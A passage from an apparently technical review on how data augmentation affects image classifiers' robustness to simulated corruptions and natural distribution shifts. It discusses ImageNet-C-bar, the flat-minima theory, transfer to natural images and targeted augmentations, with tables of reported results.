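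A second experiment kept the operations the same and changed only which of their results the model saw. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions, and trained models on fixed subsets:

- About 1,000 random transformations worked as well as ordinary AugMix training, which would draw around five million.
- About 100 of the closest ones did slightly better than ordinary AugMix, and the best such subsets gained around one point.
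- The most distant ones reduced accuracy by around five points.

Whether a policy ever produces a similar image therefore matters much more than how often it does. This favours broad policies, since adding operations for new kinds of corruption only slightly reduces accuracy on those already covered.

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with a different measure. Its method blends randomly transformed copies of an image, as AugMix does, but draws the transformations from broader families of random filters, smooth warps and colour changes. For each corrupted ImageNet image, the paper measured the cosine distance to the most similar of 100 augmented versions of the same photograph, using features from a network trained without labels. The average distance was 0.0254 to the clean photograph, 0.0175 with AugMix and 0.0077 with PRIME. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C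 rose in the same order, from 38.1% with ordinary training to 48.3% with AugMix and 55.0% with PRIME.

PRIME also shows that banning specific operations does little to keep similar corruptions out of training. It leaves out added noise because most corruption tests forbid training on it. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, random colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%, because blending a photograph with a recoloured copy can leave noise-like specks. Random warps raised it only to 30.1%, but they helped more with blur. AugMix's blends look more like blur than PRIME's do, and on CIFAR-100-C AugMix scored higher than PRIME on defocus blur (76.2% to 74.0%) and motion blur (72.6% to 70.5%).

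### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this:

1. They made 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, at ten severities each, and kept the images recognisable to people.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each, on which an ordinary model's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
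3. For every corruption in a candidate set, they measured the distance between its average feature and that of the nearest ImageNet-C corruption.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to these distances on average, and kept the top ten.

Matching the difficulty matters because severe distortions tend to be far from everything, so choosing corruptions by distance alone would mostly select the hardest ones. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The final set has five kinds of noise (blue, brown, plasma, Perlin and single-frequency), concentric waves, checkerboards, bright sparkles, inverse sparkles and a distortion like light refracted through water. A version for CIFAR-10 shares some of these and adds others, such as lines, ripples and colour fringes.

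The table gives a ResNet-50's average error on both test sets and how much each method reduced it. The results for learned noise and DeepAugment come from models that other researchers trained with different settings, so those gains are approximate.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
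| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Original and stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a random square, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through perturbed networks, keeps more than half of its gain, both alone and combined with AugMix. Broad methods therefore seem to give some robustness to corruptions they don't resemble, while narrow methods help mostly with corruptions similar to the ones they apply.

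The new corruptions aren't harder for robust models in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as a different architecture or more training data. These models' error was between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while every augmentation method in the table had higher error on ImageNet-C-bar.

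The surviving average gains come mostly from a few corruptions. Blue noise, single-frequency noise and concentric waves account for more than four fifths of the improvement from AugMix, and the same is true of DeepAugment with AugMix. The combined method reduced error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but only from 76.7% to 74.3% on inverse sparkles. Blue noise may not belong in the set, since it resembles impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure placed the two far apart because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. Without blue noise and checkerboards, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2% and AutoAugment's 57.3%, almost the same as the 57.4% with default augmentation. AugMix's error would still be about three points lower than the default.

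Similarity also doesn't explain the result for stylised images. These repainted photographs don't look much like the corruptions in either set, but the benefit of training on them was two thirds smaller on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that style transfer mainly changes texture and so helps with fine-grained distortions, which are less common there.

### Methods that do better on the new corruptions

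A method that resembles the new corruptions more than the old ones should gain more on the C-bar sets. Siedel and colleagues found two such cases. The table gives the accuracy of a Wide ResNet, using the best of three runs for each method:

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) | CIFAR-100-C-bar (%) | TinyImageNet-C (%) | TinyImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
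| Baseline | 71.6 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Random erasing | 72.9 | 78.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 | 53.0 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1 | 84.3 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 39.6 | 37.4 |

Random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C but 7.9 on CIFAR-10-C-bar, probably because the lines, checkerboards and sparkles in the latter cover parts of an image and leave the rest intact, as erased rectangles do. CutMix's pasted patches also cover parts of an image, which may be why Mixup and CutMix together did much better on the new corruption sets. On CIFAR-100, the pair was ten points behind AugMix on the original corruptions and level with it on the new ones.

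On TinyImageNet, Mixup and CutMix scored four points higher than AugMix on the new corruptions. But they also raised accuracy on clean images by 6.3 points, compared with 0.4 for AugMix, so most of their 7.1-point gain on the new corruptions may come from better classification in general. That explanation is less likely on CIFAR-10, where they added 9.8 points on the new corruptions and only 2.0 on clean images. The ranking of augmentation methods therefore depends heavily on which corruptions a test includes.

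### Holding out transformations

Mintun and colleagues propose treating robustness as a second learning problem on top of classification, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption and many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, it is easy to choose a method that suits the test by accident.

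The proposed remedy is a separate validation set, as is usual in machine learning, but of transformations instead of images. Researchers would tune a method on one group of corruptions and report its error on a second group that looks different from the first. Both groups could use the same photographs.

A held-out set of corruptions tests robustness to unseen corruptions only as long as training methods don't use similar ones. Vaish and colleagues add waves to training images and report results on ImageNet-C-bar, but two of its ten corruptions are single-frequency noise and concentric waves. A gain on those two would mainly show that the model has learned to handle waves. Reporting the minimal sample distance next to the score would reveal such overlaps, although the mistake over blue noise shows that the measure can miss them. The measure also requires examples of the corruption, so it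 can't be used to estimate how well a model will perform under a condition nobody has thought of.

### The flat-minima theory

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, looked for a condition under which an augmentation helps with any shift, whether or not the augmentation resembles that shift. Their theory concerns a model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. Earlier work had linked flat minima to better accuracy under shift.

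The condition is that the augmentation can produce every image in some neighbourhood of the original. If $\delta$ is the change that augmentation makes to an image $x$, there must be a radius $\gamma_A>0$ such that

$$P_A(x+\delta\mid x)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad\|\delta\|\le\gamma_A$$

The argument then has three steps.

**Changes to the image and to the parameters can have the same effect.** For small changes, a model's output is roughly linear in both. A change $\delta$ to the image alters the output by $J_x\delta$, and a change $\Delta$ to the parameters alters it by $J_\theta\Delta$, where $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ are matrices of slopes. The effects are equal when $J_x\delta=J_\theta\Delta$. This equation has a solution whose size is at most

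$$\|\delta\|\le\frac{\sigma^\theta_{\max}}{\sigma^x_{\min}}\,\|\Delta\|$$

Here $\sigma^\theta_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J_\theta$, the strongest response to a change in the parameters, and $\sigma^x_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $J_x$. For example, in the model $f=\theta x$ with $\theta=2$ and $x=3$, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and so does raising $x$ by 0.15. So if the loss is zero for every input within 0.15 of $x$, it is also zero for every parameter within 0.1 of $\theta$.

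**Augmentation therefore rules out the sharpest minima.** A very flexible model can fit the original images perfectly and still be wrong immediately around them. Its minimum then has no flat region. A model that also fits every augmented image must have zero loss throughout the neighbourhood. By the first step, its minimum is flat up to a radius $\gamma_\Theta$, equal to $\gamma_A$ divided by the largest value of the ratio above over the training images.

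**Flatness tightens a bound on error under shift.** Let $D$ be the distribution of the original images and $T$ that of the test. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the test error is less than

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_{\text{aug}}+\tfrac12\text{Div}(D,T)+\max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(N/v_k)}{N}+\frac{\ln(M/\eta)}{N}}$$

The first term is the error on the $N$ augmented training images. The last term depends on $M$, the number of regions of radius $\gamma_\Theta$ needed to cover all possible parameters, and on $v_k$, which measures the complexity of the models in region $k$. Augmentations that cover a wider area around the original images make $\gamma_\Theta$ larger and $M$ smaller, which lowers the bound.

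The middle term, half the divergence, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $T$ give to any one set of images. It compares the test images with the original images and doesn't involve the augmentation. A given value of $\gamma_A$ therefore improves the bound by the same amount for fog, blur and sketches, so the theory can't predict which of them an augmentation will help with.

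The bound is also very loose for visible corruptions. If a simple noise detector flags 95% of noisy images and 5% of clean ones, the middle term is at least 0.9, so the bound allows an error of at least 90% however good the augmentation is. The link between the two radii is also weak. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured a largest parameter singular value of 52.56 and a smallest image singular value of 0.20. They consider these values moderate, but their ratio is about 263, so covering every image within a radius of 1 guarantees flatness only within a radius of about 0.004.

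The proofs assume that the linear approximation holds, that the slope matrices have full rank, that the model can represent any function and that it reaches zero loss on the augmented data. They cover only label-preserving augmentations, which excludes Mixup and CutMix. The second step compares the sharpest possible solutions with and without augmentation, which ordinary training may not find.

In this theory, wider coverage can only help as long as the model still fits the augmented data. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, reach a more cautious conclusion about ordinary test accuracy. They start from an earlier bound on the gap between training and test loss:

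$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{m}\,I(S;W)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $R$ reflects how much the loss varies, and $I(S;W)$ is how much information the trained model $W$ retains about its training set $S$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $R$ is 0.5, so a model that retains 1,000 nats about 50,000 images has a gap of at most 0.1. Augmentation can reduce the information retained, but Bouyahia and colleagues add two penalties, one for the difference between augmented and original data and one for sensitivity to the choice of augmentation. Moderate changes to the images should work best, because small ones do little to prevent memorisation and large ones increase both penalties. Their experiments used small rotations and shifts of simple greyscale images and did not test distribution shift.

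### Does closeness to the originals predict robustness?

Almost no popular augmentation meets a strict reading of Yoo and Yoon's condition. A CIFAR image contains 3,072 numbers, and a few random settings for rotation, colour and blending can't produce every small change to all of them. Gaussian noise meets the condition because it gives every small change some probability, but training on it can make a model much less accurate on foggy images.

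Yoo and Yoon tested a looser version of the condition by measuring the share of augmented images that lie within a fixed distance of the original. The table compares this share with error on corrupted images. StyleAug is a form of style transfer. The ImageNet results come from one run of a ResNet-18.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100 images within 0.5 (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet images within 40 (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) |
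|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.1 | – | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 9.93 | 42.6 | 1.13 | 69.3 |
| RandAugment | 3.78 | 46.6 | 0.34 | 66.9 |
| PixMix | 0.12 | 35.1 | 0.54 | 61.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 62.3 | 1.10 | 56.7 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 70.9 | 0.01 | 75.5 |

DeepAugment's results are the best evidence for the theory. On CIFAR-100 it produces almost no images close to the originals and raises the error, while on ImageNet it produces many close images and has the lowest error. StyleAug produces almost no close images on either dataset and does badly on both.

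Beyond this rough division, the share of nearby images is a poor predictor of how much an augmentation helps. Yoo and Yoon conclude that denser coverage brings larger gains, but on CIFAR-100 PixMix has about one eightieth of AugMix's share and a much lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix has the highest share but gives almost no benefit. DeepAugment and StyleAug may also have failed on CIFAR-100 simply because they made the models worse at recognising objects even without corruption. They reduced accuracy on clean images from 64.8% to 49.3% and 38.8%, respectively.

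Yoo and Yoon also report very low errors on the C-bar versions of CIFAR, but those results are hard to trust. PixMix's error is 1.05% on CIFAR-10-C-bar and 4.25% on clean test images. Corrupting images shouldn't make them easier to classify, so the corrupted images may have come from the training set.

### PACS and OfficeHome

Yoo and Yoon also tested the augmentations on PACS and OfficeHome, where the shift is one of style. They trained a ResNet-50 without the usual augmentations and averaged accuracy over three runs:

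| Augmentation | PACS (%) | OfficeHome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 68.2 |
| AugMix | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 64.4 | 44.7 |
| StyleAug | 83.7 | 64.5 |

Yoo and Yoon consider these results consistent with the theory, but only AugMix clearly fits it on both datasets. PixMix produces some nearby images but lost 4.5 points on OfficeHome. StyleAug, which produces almost none, was the best method on PACS. DeepAugment lost 23.5 points on OfficeHome, although it produced almost as many nearby images as AugMix on ImageNet photographs. Yoo and Yoon don't report the share of nearby images for PACS or OfficeHome, so DeepAugment's share could be lower there. The abstract of the 2026 version, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, mentions only the CIFAR and ImageNet tests.

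Similarity better explains StyleAug's success on PACS, because most PACS domains consist of artworks or drawings. OfficeHome also contains artistic images, but StyleAug reduced accuracy there by 3.7 points. This may be because OfficeHome has many more classes, so the model may need colour and texture to distinguish some of them.

Each account is more useful for a different question. Similarity between augmentations and corruptions explains why Patch Gaussian matches AugMix on one set of corruptions and falls behind on another. A bound that treats all shifts alike can't explain this. Closeness of the augmented images to the originals may explain why the same method can help on one dataset and damage the model on another, even when the test corruptions are the same kinds. Mintun and colleagues' measure doesn't address that damage, because it counts only the nearest transformation and ignores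 how badly the others distort the image.

Yoo and Yoon suggest using closeness to decide which augmentations to combine. By that reasoning, AugMix should help DeepAugment or StyleAug by adding images close to the originals, which neither produces, while combining DeepAugment with StyleAug should add little. On CIFAR-100-C, adding AugMix reduced DeepAugment's error from 62.3% to 43.5% and StyleAug's from 70.9% to 49.1%, but neither combination improved on AugMix alone, which had 42.6% error. Combining DeepAugment with StyleAug helped more than expected, giving 53.5% error, nearly nine points below DeepAugment alone.

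## Do gains on simulated corruptions carry over to natural images?

Gains on simulated corruptions have carried over to some natural images but not others. Augmentation helps with real blur and artistic renditions, which alter texture and fine detail, but it has done little for newly collected photographs or pictures from another country. In 2020, two research groups drew opposite general conclusions, mainly because they tested different shifts.

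### 204 models on new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer of robustness from simulated to natural shift. Most of the conditions were corruptions at various severities, and seven were natural shifts. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two sets of single video frames.

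To measure effective robustness, Taori and colleagues fitted their line of expected accuracy to 78 models that were not trained for robustness or on extra data. The line explained nearly all the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet.

Another 86 models used some method meant to improve robustness. Many relied on adversarial training or a changed architecture, but the group also included these augmented ResNet-50s:

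| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| Cutout | 77.1 | 43.8 | −0.65 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 44.7 | −1.10 |
| Original and stylised images | 74.6 | 47.9 | +0.55 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 48.2 | −0.54 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| Four of the test corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | +0.05 |
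| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |

Accuracy on corruptions varies by 17 points in this table, while effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies by less than two and follows no clear order. DeepAugment has the highest value, but four ordinary ResNet-50s in the same collection range from −0.77 to +0.31, so its lead is weak evidence of a real effect. Across all models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and at −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet.

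Training a model on images with altered colour saturation made it barely more robust to natural changes between video frames. Its accuracy fell by only 1% when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. But when Taori and colleagues counted each model's worst prediction among similar neighbouring frames, accuracy fell by 18% for the model trained on altered saturation and 19% for the ordinary model.

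AutoAugment and RandAugment models counted as ordinary models, so they helped set the baseline that other models had to exceed. This probably made little difference. For one large network, EfficientNet-B5, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.17 points with its usual training, 0.25 with AutoAugment and 0.08 with RandAugment.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception to the negative result, although the gains were small and inconsistent. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but a network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone doesn't seem to explain the gains.

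### Renditions, blur, storefronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the claim that robustness methods don't help with natural shifts. Besides ImageNet-R, they built three datasets that each isolate a different kind of change.

Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, found on Flickr by searching for a class name and the word "blurry". StreetView StoreFronts tests whether a model can recognise 20 types of business. Its 200,000 training pictures come from the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only one factor, either the camera, the year or the country.

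The 48,000 training pictures in DeepFashion Remixed show clothes at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Each of the eight shifted test sets changes the size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom. A picture can show several items, so the score is mean average precision (mAP).

The table gives results for a ResNet-50. All columns except the last two show error rates.

| Training method | Ordinary photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Real blur (%) | Storefronts, in-distribution (%) | Storefronts, France (%) | Clothes, in-distribution (mAP) | Clothes, shifted (mAP) |
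|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 28.5 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 | – | – | – | – |

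Every augmentation in the table reduced error on real blur, and the methods ranked almost the same as on the simulated blurs of ImageNet-C. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error on simulated blur from 65% to 45%, but on real blur only from 58.7% to 51.7%, so about a third of the gain carried over. Better classification in general can't explain the improvement, because the combined method slightly raised error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The test is small, and the difference between AugMix and DeepAugment is only two photographs.

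The ordinary model's error on storefront images roughly doubled when the images came from France, where buildings and shop designs look different. AugMix, the best method, reduced that error by only 1.3 points. Changing the camera or the year raised the ordinary model's error by at most 1.4 points, so augmentation had little added error to remove in those tests.

On clothing images, AugMix raised the in-distribution score by 2.8 points and the average shifted score by 2.2. Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method improved the shifted scores much beyond what its in-distribution score would explain. On this dataset, they agree with Taori and colleagues.

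### Where the disagreement came from

The two groups' conclusions conflict mostly because they tested different shifts, and each group was right about the images it tested. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their tests. In those tests, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but about zero on ImageNetV2.

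ImageNet-R changes textures, which these augmentations also distort. ImageNetV2 contains the same kind of photograph as ImageNet, so augmentations have no obvious change to imitate. Some of the drop on ImageNetV2 may not be a failure of robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that correcting for statistical bias in how the set was built reduces the drop from 11–14% to 3.6%. Taori and colleagues point out that people are about equally accurate on both sets, which suggests that the new photographs aren't inherently much harder.

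The groups were also considering different models. Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to a late-2019 version of the other study, which predated DeepAugment. Its general conclusion about robustness methods covered many adversarially trained networks, which often lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. Even among the later models, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 overall, but it was 0.76 among models with other robustness methods, a group that includes the augmented ones.

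Gains in raw accuracy can also overstate gains in effective robustness. AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points, to 58.9%, but it also reduced error on ordinary photographs of the same classes to 7.1%. An ordinary ResNet-101 had the same error on those photographs and 60.7% error on ImageNet-R. By this rough comparison, only about 1.8 of AugMix's 5.0 points exceed the gain expected from a better classifier. Huang and colleagues measured a total gain of only 2.2 points for AugMix, so its benefit also depends on the training setup. The gain from combining DeepAugment with AugMix is much clearer, since error on ImageNet-R fell by 10.7 points while error on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

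### Does resemblance decide what carries over?

Using minimal sample distance, Mintun and colleagues found that augmentation helps most with simulated corruptions that resemble the images it produces. The same may be true of real conditions. If so, gains on simulated corruptions should carry over to natural images that resemble them, but Mintun and colleagues did not test this.

Some results fit the idea that augmentation helps more when it resembles the test images. In tests by Taori and colleagues, training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on frames from YouTube videos by 6.3 points, with an effective robustness of 5.4. Online videos are compressed, so the augmentation probably resembled the test images. The gain did not extend consistently to other natural shifts. In driving experiments by Jeong and colleagues, realistic generated night scenes helped far more than crude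 darkening, although the two also differed in other ways.

The clothing results fit less well. Random erasing covers parts of an image much as a real obstruction would, but it raised the score on heavily hidden clothes only from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which covers no part of the image, raised it more, to 43.2.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) came closer to a systematic test in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models trained to label every pixel of street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset, first on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at middle severity, and then on ACDC, a dataset of similar streets photographed in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how closely the models' scores on the two datasets were correlated.

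| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The low value for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The other results suggest that how much a corruption looks like a real condition is a poor guide to how well it predicts performance in that condition. Simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well even though the two look different to people, and simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

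These correlations probably overstate the link, because a better model tends to score higher on both kinds of image. An earlier study found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour changes and accuracy on video. Taori and colleagues found values between about 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed the difference partly to their control for ordinary accuracy. The choice of severity may also matter, since *CNS-Bench* found that model rankings can change with the strength of a corruption.

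Agnihotri and colleagues also compared models rather than augmentations. A direct test of the proposal would measure how closely several augmentations resemble real fog, for instance, and then check whether the closest ones help most. Neither they nor Mintun and colleagues did this.

### The best method changes with the dataset

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods, including augmentation, pretraining, different architectures and algorithms designed for new domains. Two of their six datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, come from real applications. The other four show simple shapes or objects under controlled conditions.

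They also separated three kinds of shift. In a dataset of coloured shapes, most hearts might be red during training, which makes colour a spurious feature. Red shapes might instead be rare in training, or missing altogether. In all three cases, the test set contained every combination of colour and shape in equal numbers.

Pretraining on ImageNet and the standard ImageNet augmentations often gave large gains, but no method was always best. CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an image, such as its colour, and keep the rest, did best on average when the problem was a spurious feature. Pretraining did best when some attribute values were rare in the training data. When values were missing from training altogether, pretraining did best on the simple datasets but not on the two real ones, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Augmentation or an algorithm that hides the domain from the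 classifier did best on Camelyon17, and a change of architecture did best on iWildCam.

AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix gave less consistent results than the standard augmentations. To find out why, Wiles and colleagues tested RandAugment's operations one at a time. Inverting colours helped on two of the simple datasets and hurt on the other two and on iWildCam. Changing colour strength helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17, even though its hospitals differ mainly in the colour of their stains. This may be because the operation only makes colours stronger or weaker, which may not imitate a different stain well.

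Results also depend on the task. Every method was almost perfect when the model had to name the colour of a shape it had never seen, instead of the shape of an object in a new colour. Augmentation did poorly when the training set was small. Wiles and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from the dataset alone which method will work, so success on a corruption test is a weak reason to choose a method for a hospital or a wildlife camera.

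### Matching points in degraded photographs

More recently, *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (Chong, 2025) tested models that match points between two pictures of the same kind of object, such as the left ears of two cats, rather than classify images. The simulated test applied 14 conditions, including blur, rain and rotation, to 1,464 image pairs. The natural test used photographs with real degradation. The score is the percentage of points placed close enough to the correct position, with a tolerance of 10% of the object's longer side.

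| Training method | Simulated conditions (%) | Real degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| RandAugment | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| AutoAugment | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| AugMix | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| AugMix without geometric operations | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| The same, with consistency loss | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| Geometric changes with corrected labels | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| Both kinds, applied in sequence | 60.7 | 64.3 |
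| Both kinds, as separate added datasets | 60.8 | 64.5 |

All three standard policies reduced accuracy on both tests. Rotating or shifting a picture doesn't change its class label, but it moves the cat's ear, so the ear's labeled coordinates become wrong unless the program moves them too. Chong therefore removed the geometric operations from AugMix and added separate ones that correct the coordinates.

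The two tests rank the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, and the best method gained just under two points on each. Small gains on the simulated test did not always carry over. Geometric changes alone and AugMix without geometric operations each improved the simulated score by 0.2 or 0.3 points but slightly reduced the natural one. The degraded photographs have no clear versions for comparison, so the test can't separate robustness from better matching in general.

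Wiemann and colleagues' interleaved noise helped slightly on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but less when AugMix was already in use. *CNS-Bench* reported a gain on ImageNet-R from training on half generated and half original images. Accuracy on ImageNet itself did not change significantly, so better ordinary classification is unlikely to explain that gain.

### Evidence by type of shift

| Natural shift | Do gains carry over? | Main evidence |
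|---|---|---|
| Artistic renditions | Yes, for varied augmentations | DeepAugment with AugMix cut error from 63.9% to 53.2%, with little change on ordinary photographs |
| Real blur | Partly | The same method gained 7 points on real blur and 20 on simulated blur |
| Video frames | Sometimes | Training on JPEG compression added 6.3 points on YouTube frames, but such gains were inconsistent elsewhere |
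| Real weather and darkness | Unclear | Correlations between models' simulated and real scores ranged from 0.87 for snow to 0.27 for night, without a test of augmentations |
| Degraded photographs, matching points | Only with augmentation adapted to the task | Standard policies reduced accuracy, and the best adapted method added 1.8 points |
| Newly collected photographs | Little or none | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed near zero despite large gains on corruptions |
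| New country | Little | The best method reduced error on French storefronts from 56.7% to 55.4% |
| New camera or year, storefronts | Too small a shift to tell | Ordinary error rose by at most 1.4 points |
| Size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom of clothes | Little beyond ordinary accuracy | AugMix added 2.8 points in-distribution and 2.2 under shift |
| New hospital or wildlife camera | Depends on the dataset | Augmentation was among the best methods on Camelyon17 but not on iWildCam |

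## When should an augmentation be designed for one particular shift?

No general-purpose augmentation works best on every dataset, so designing one for a particular shift can help. This requires knowing which features change between domains without affecting the label, and being able to alter only those features. On datasets of wildlife photographs, tissue slides and bird recordings, such augmentations beat the best alternative by 3 to 15 points in new domains. Automated versions have also done well in tests, but they need images from the new domain or may discard useful information along with the spurious features.

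### Four kinds of feature

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, sort the features of an image by whether they vary with the domain and whether they predict the label in new domains. For camera-trap photographs, the four combinations are:

| | Predicts the species at new cameras | Doesn't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies with the camera** | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Exact trees and rocks in the background |
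| **Doesn't vary with the camera** | The animal's own appearance | The direction the animal faces |

Wild animals live only in certain places, so habitat helps a classifier identify an animal that is blurred, distant or half hidden, as many are in these photographs. For example, an African elephant is plausible in a dry Kenyan savanna but not in a Guatemalan forest.

A generic augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, changes features that vary from picture to picture but in much the same way at every camera. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies with the camera, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises the exact trees and rocks but keeps the habitat.

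### Too few domains, not too few examples

Across all possible cameras, a tree's position is unrelated to the species being classified, but in a small sample of cameras the two may be correlated by chance. If the only two savanna cameras both have a forked tree in view, a model can use forked trees to recognise savanna. More photographs from those two cameras won't correct the mistake, because every one will include a forked tree.

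Gao and colleagues study this effect in a linear model. Each domain $d$ has useful attributes $\mu_{\text{robust}}$, such as its habitat, and spurious attributes $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, such as its trees. All of them are random numbers with variance $\tau^2$. The features of each image equal these attributes plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The label depends on the object itself and on the useful attributes:

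$$y=a\cdot x_{\text{obj}}+b\cdot\mu_{\text{robust}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $x_{\text{obj}}$ describes the object, $a$ and $b$ are fixed lists of weights, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

The variance ratio $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$ measures how much domains differ from each other compared with the images within one domain. Let $D$ be the number of training domains, $p_{\text{robust}}$ the number of useful dimensions, and $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of useful and spurious dimensions together. The excess risk is the expected squared error in new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. Its size depends on a common factor:

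$$K=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|b\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

With unlimited examples from every training domain, Gao and colleagues prove the following:

$$\text{no augmentation}\ \ge\ K\Big(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\Big)\qquad\qquad \text{domain-invariant}\ =\ K$$

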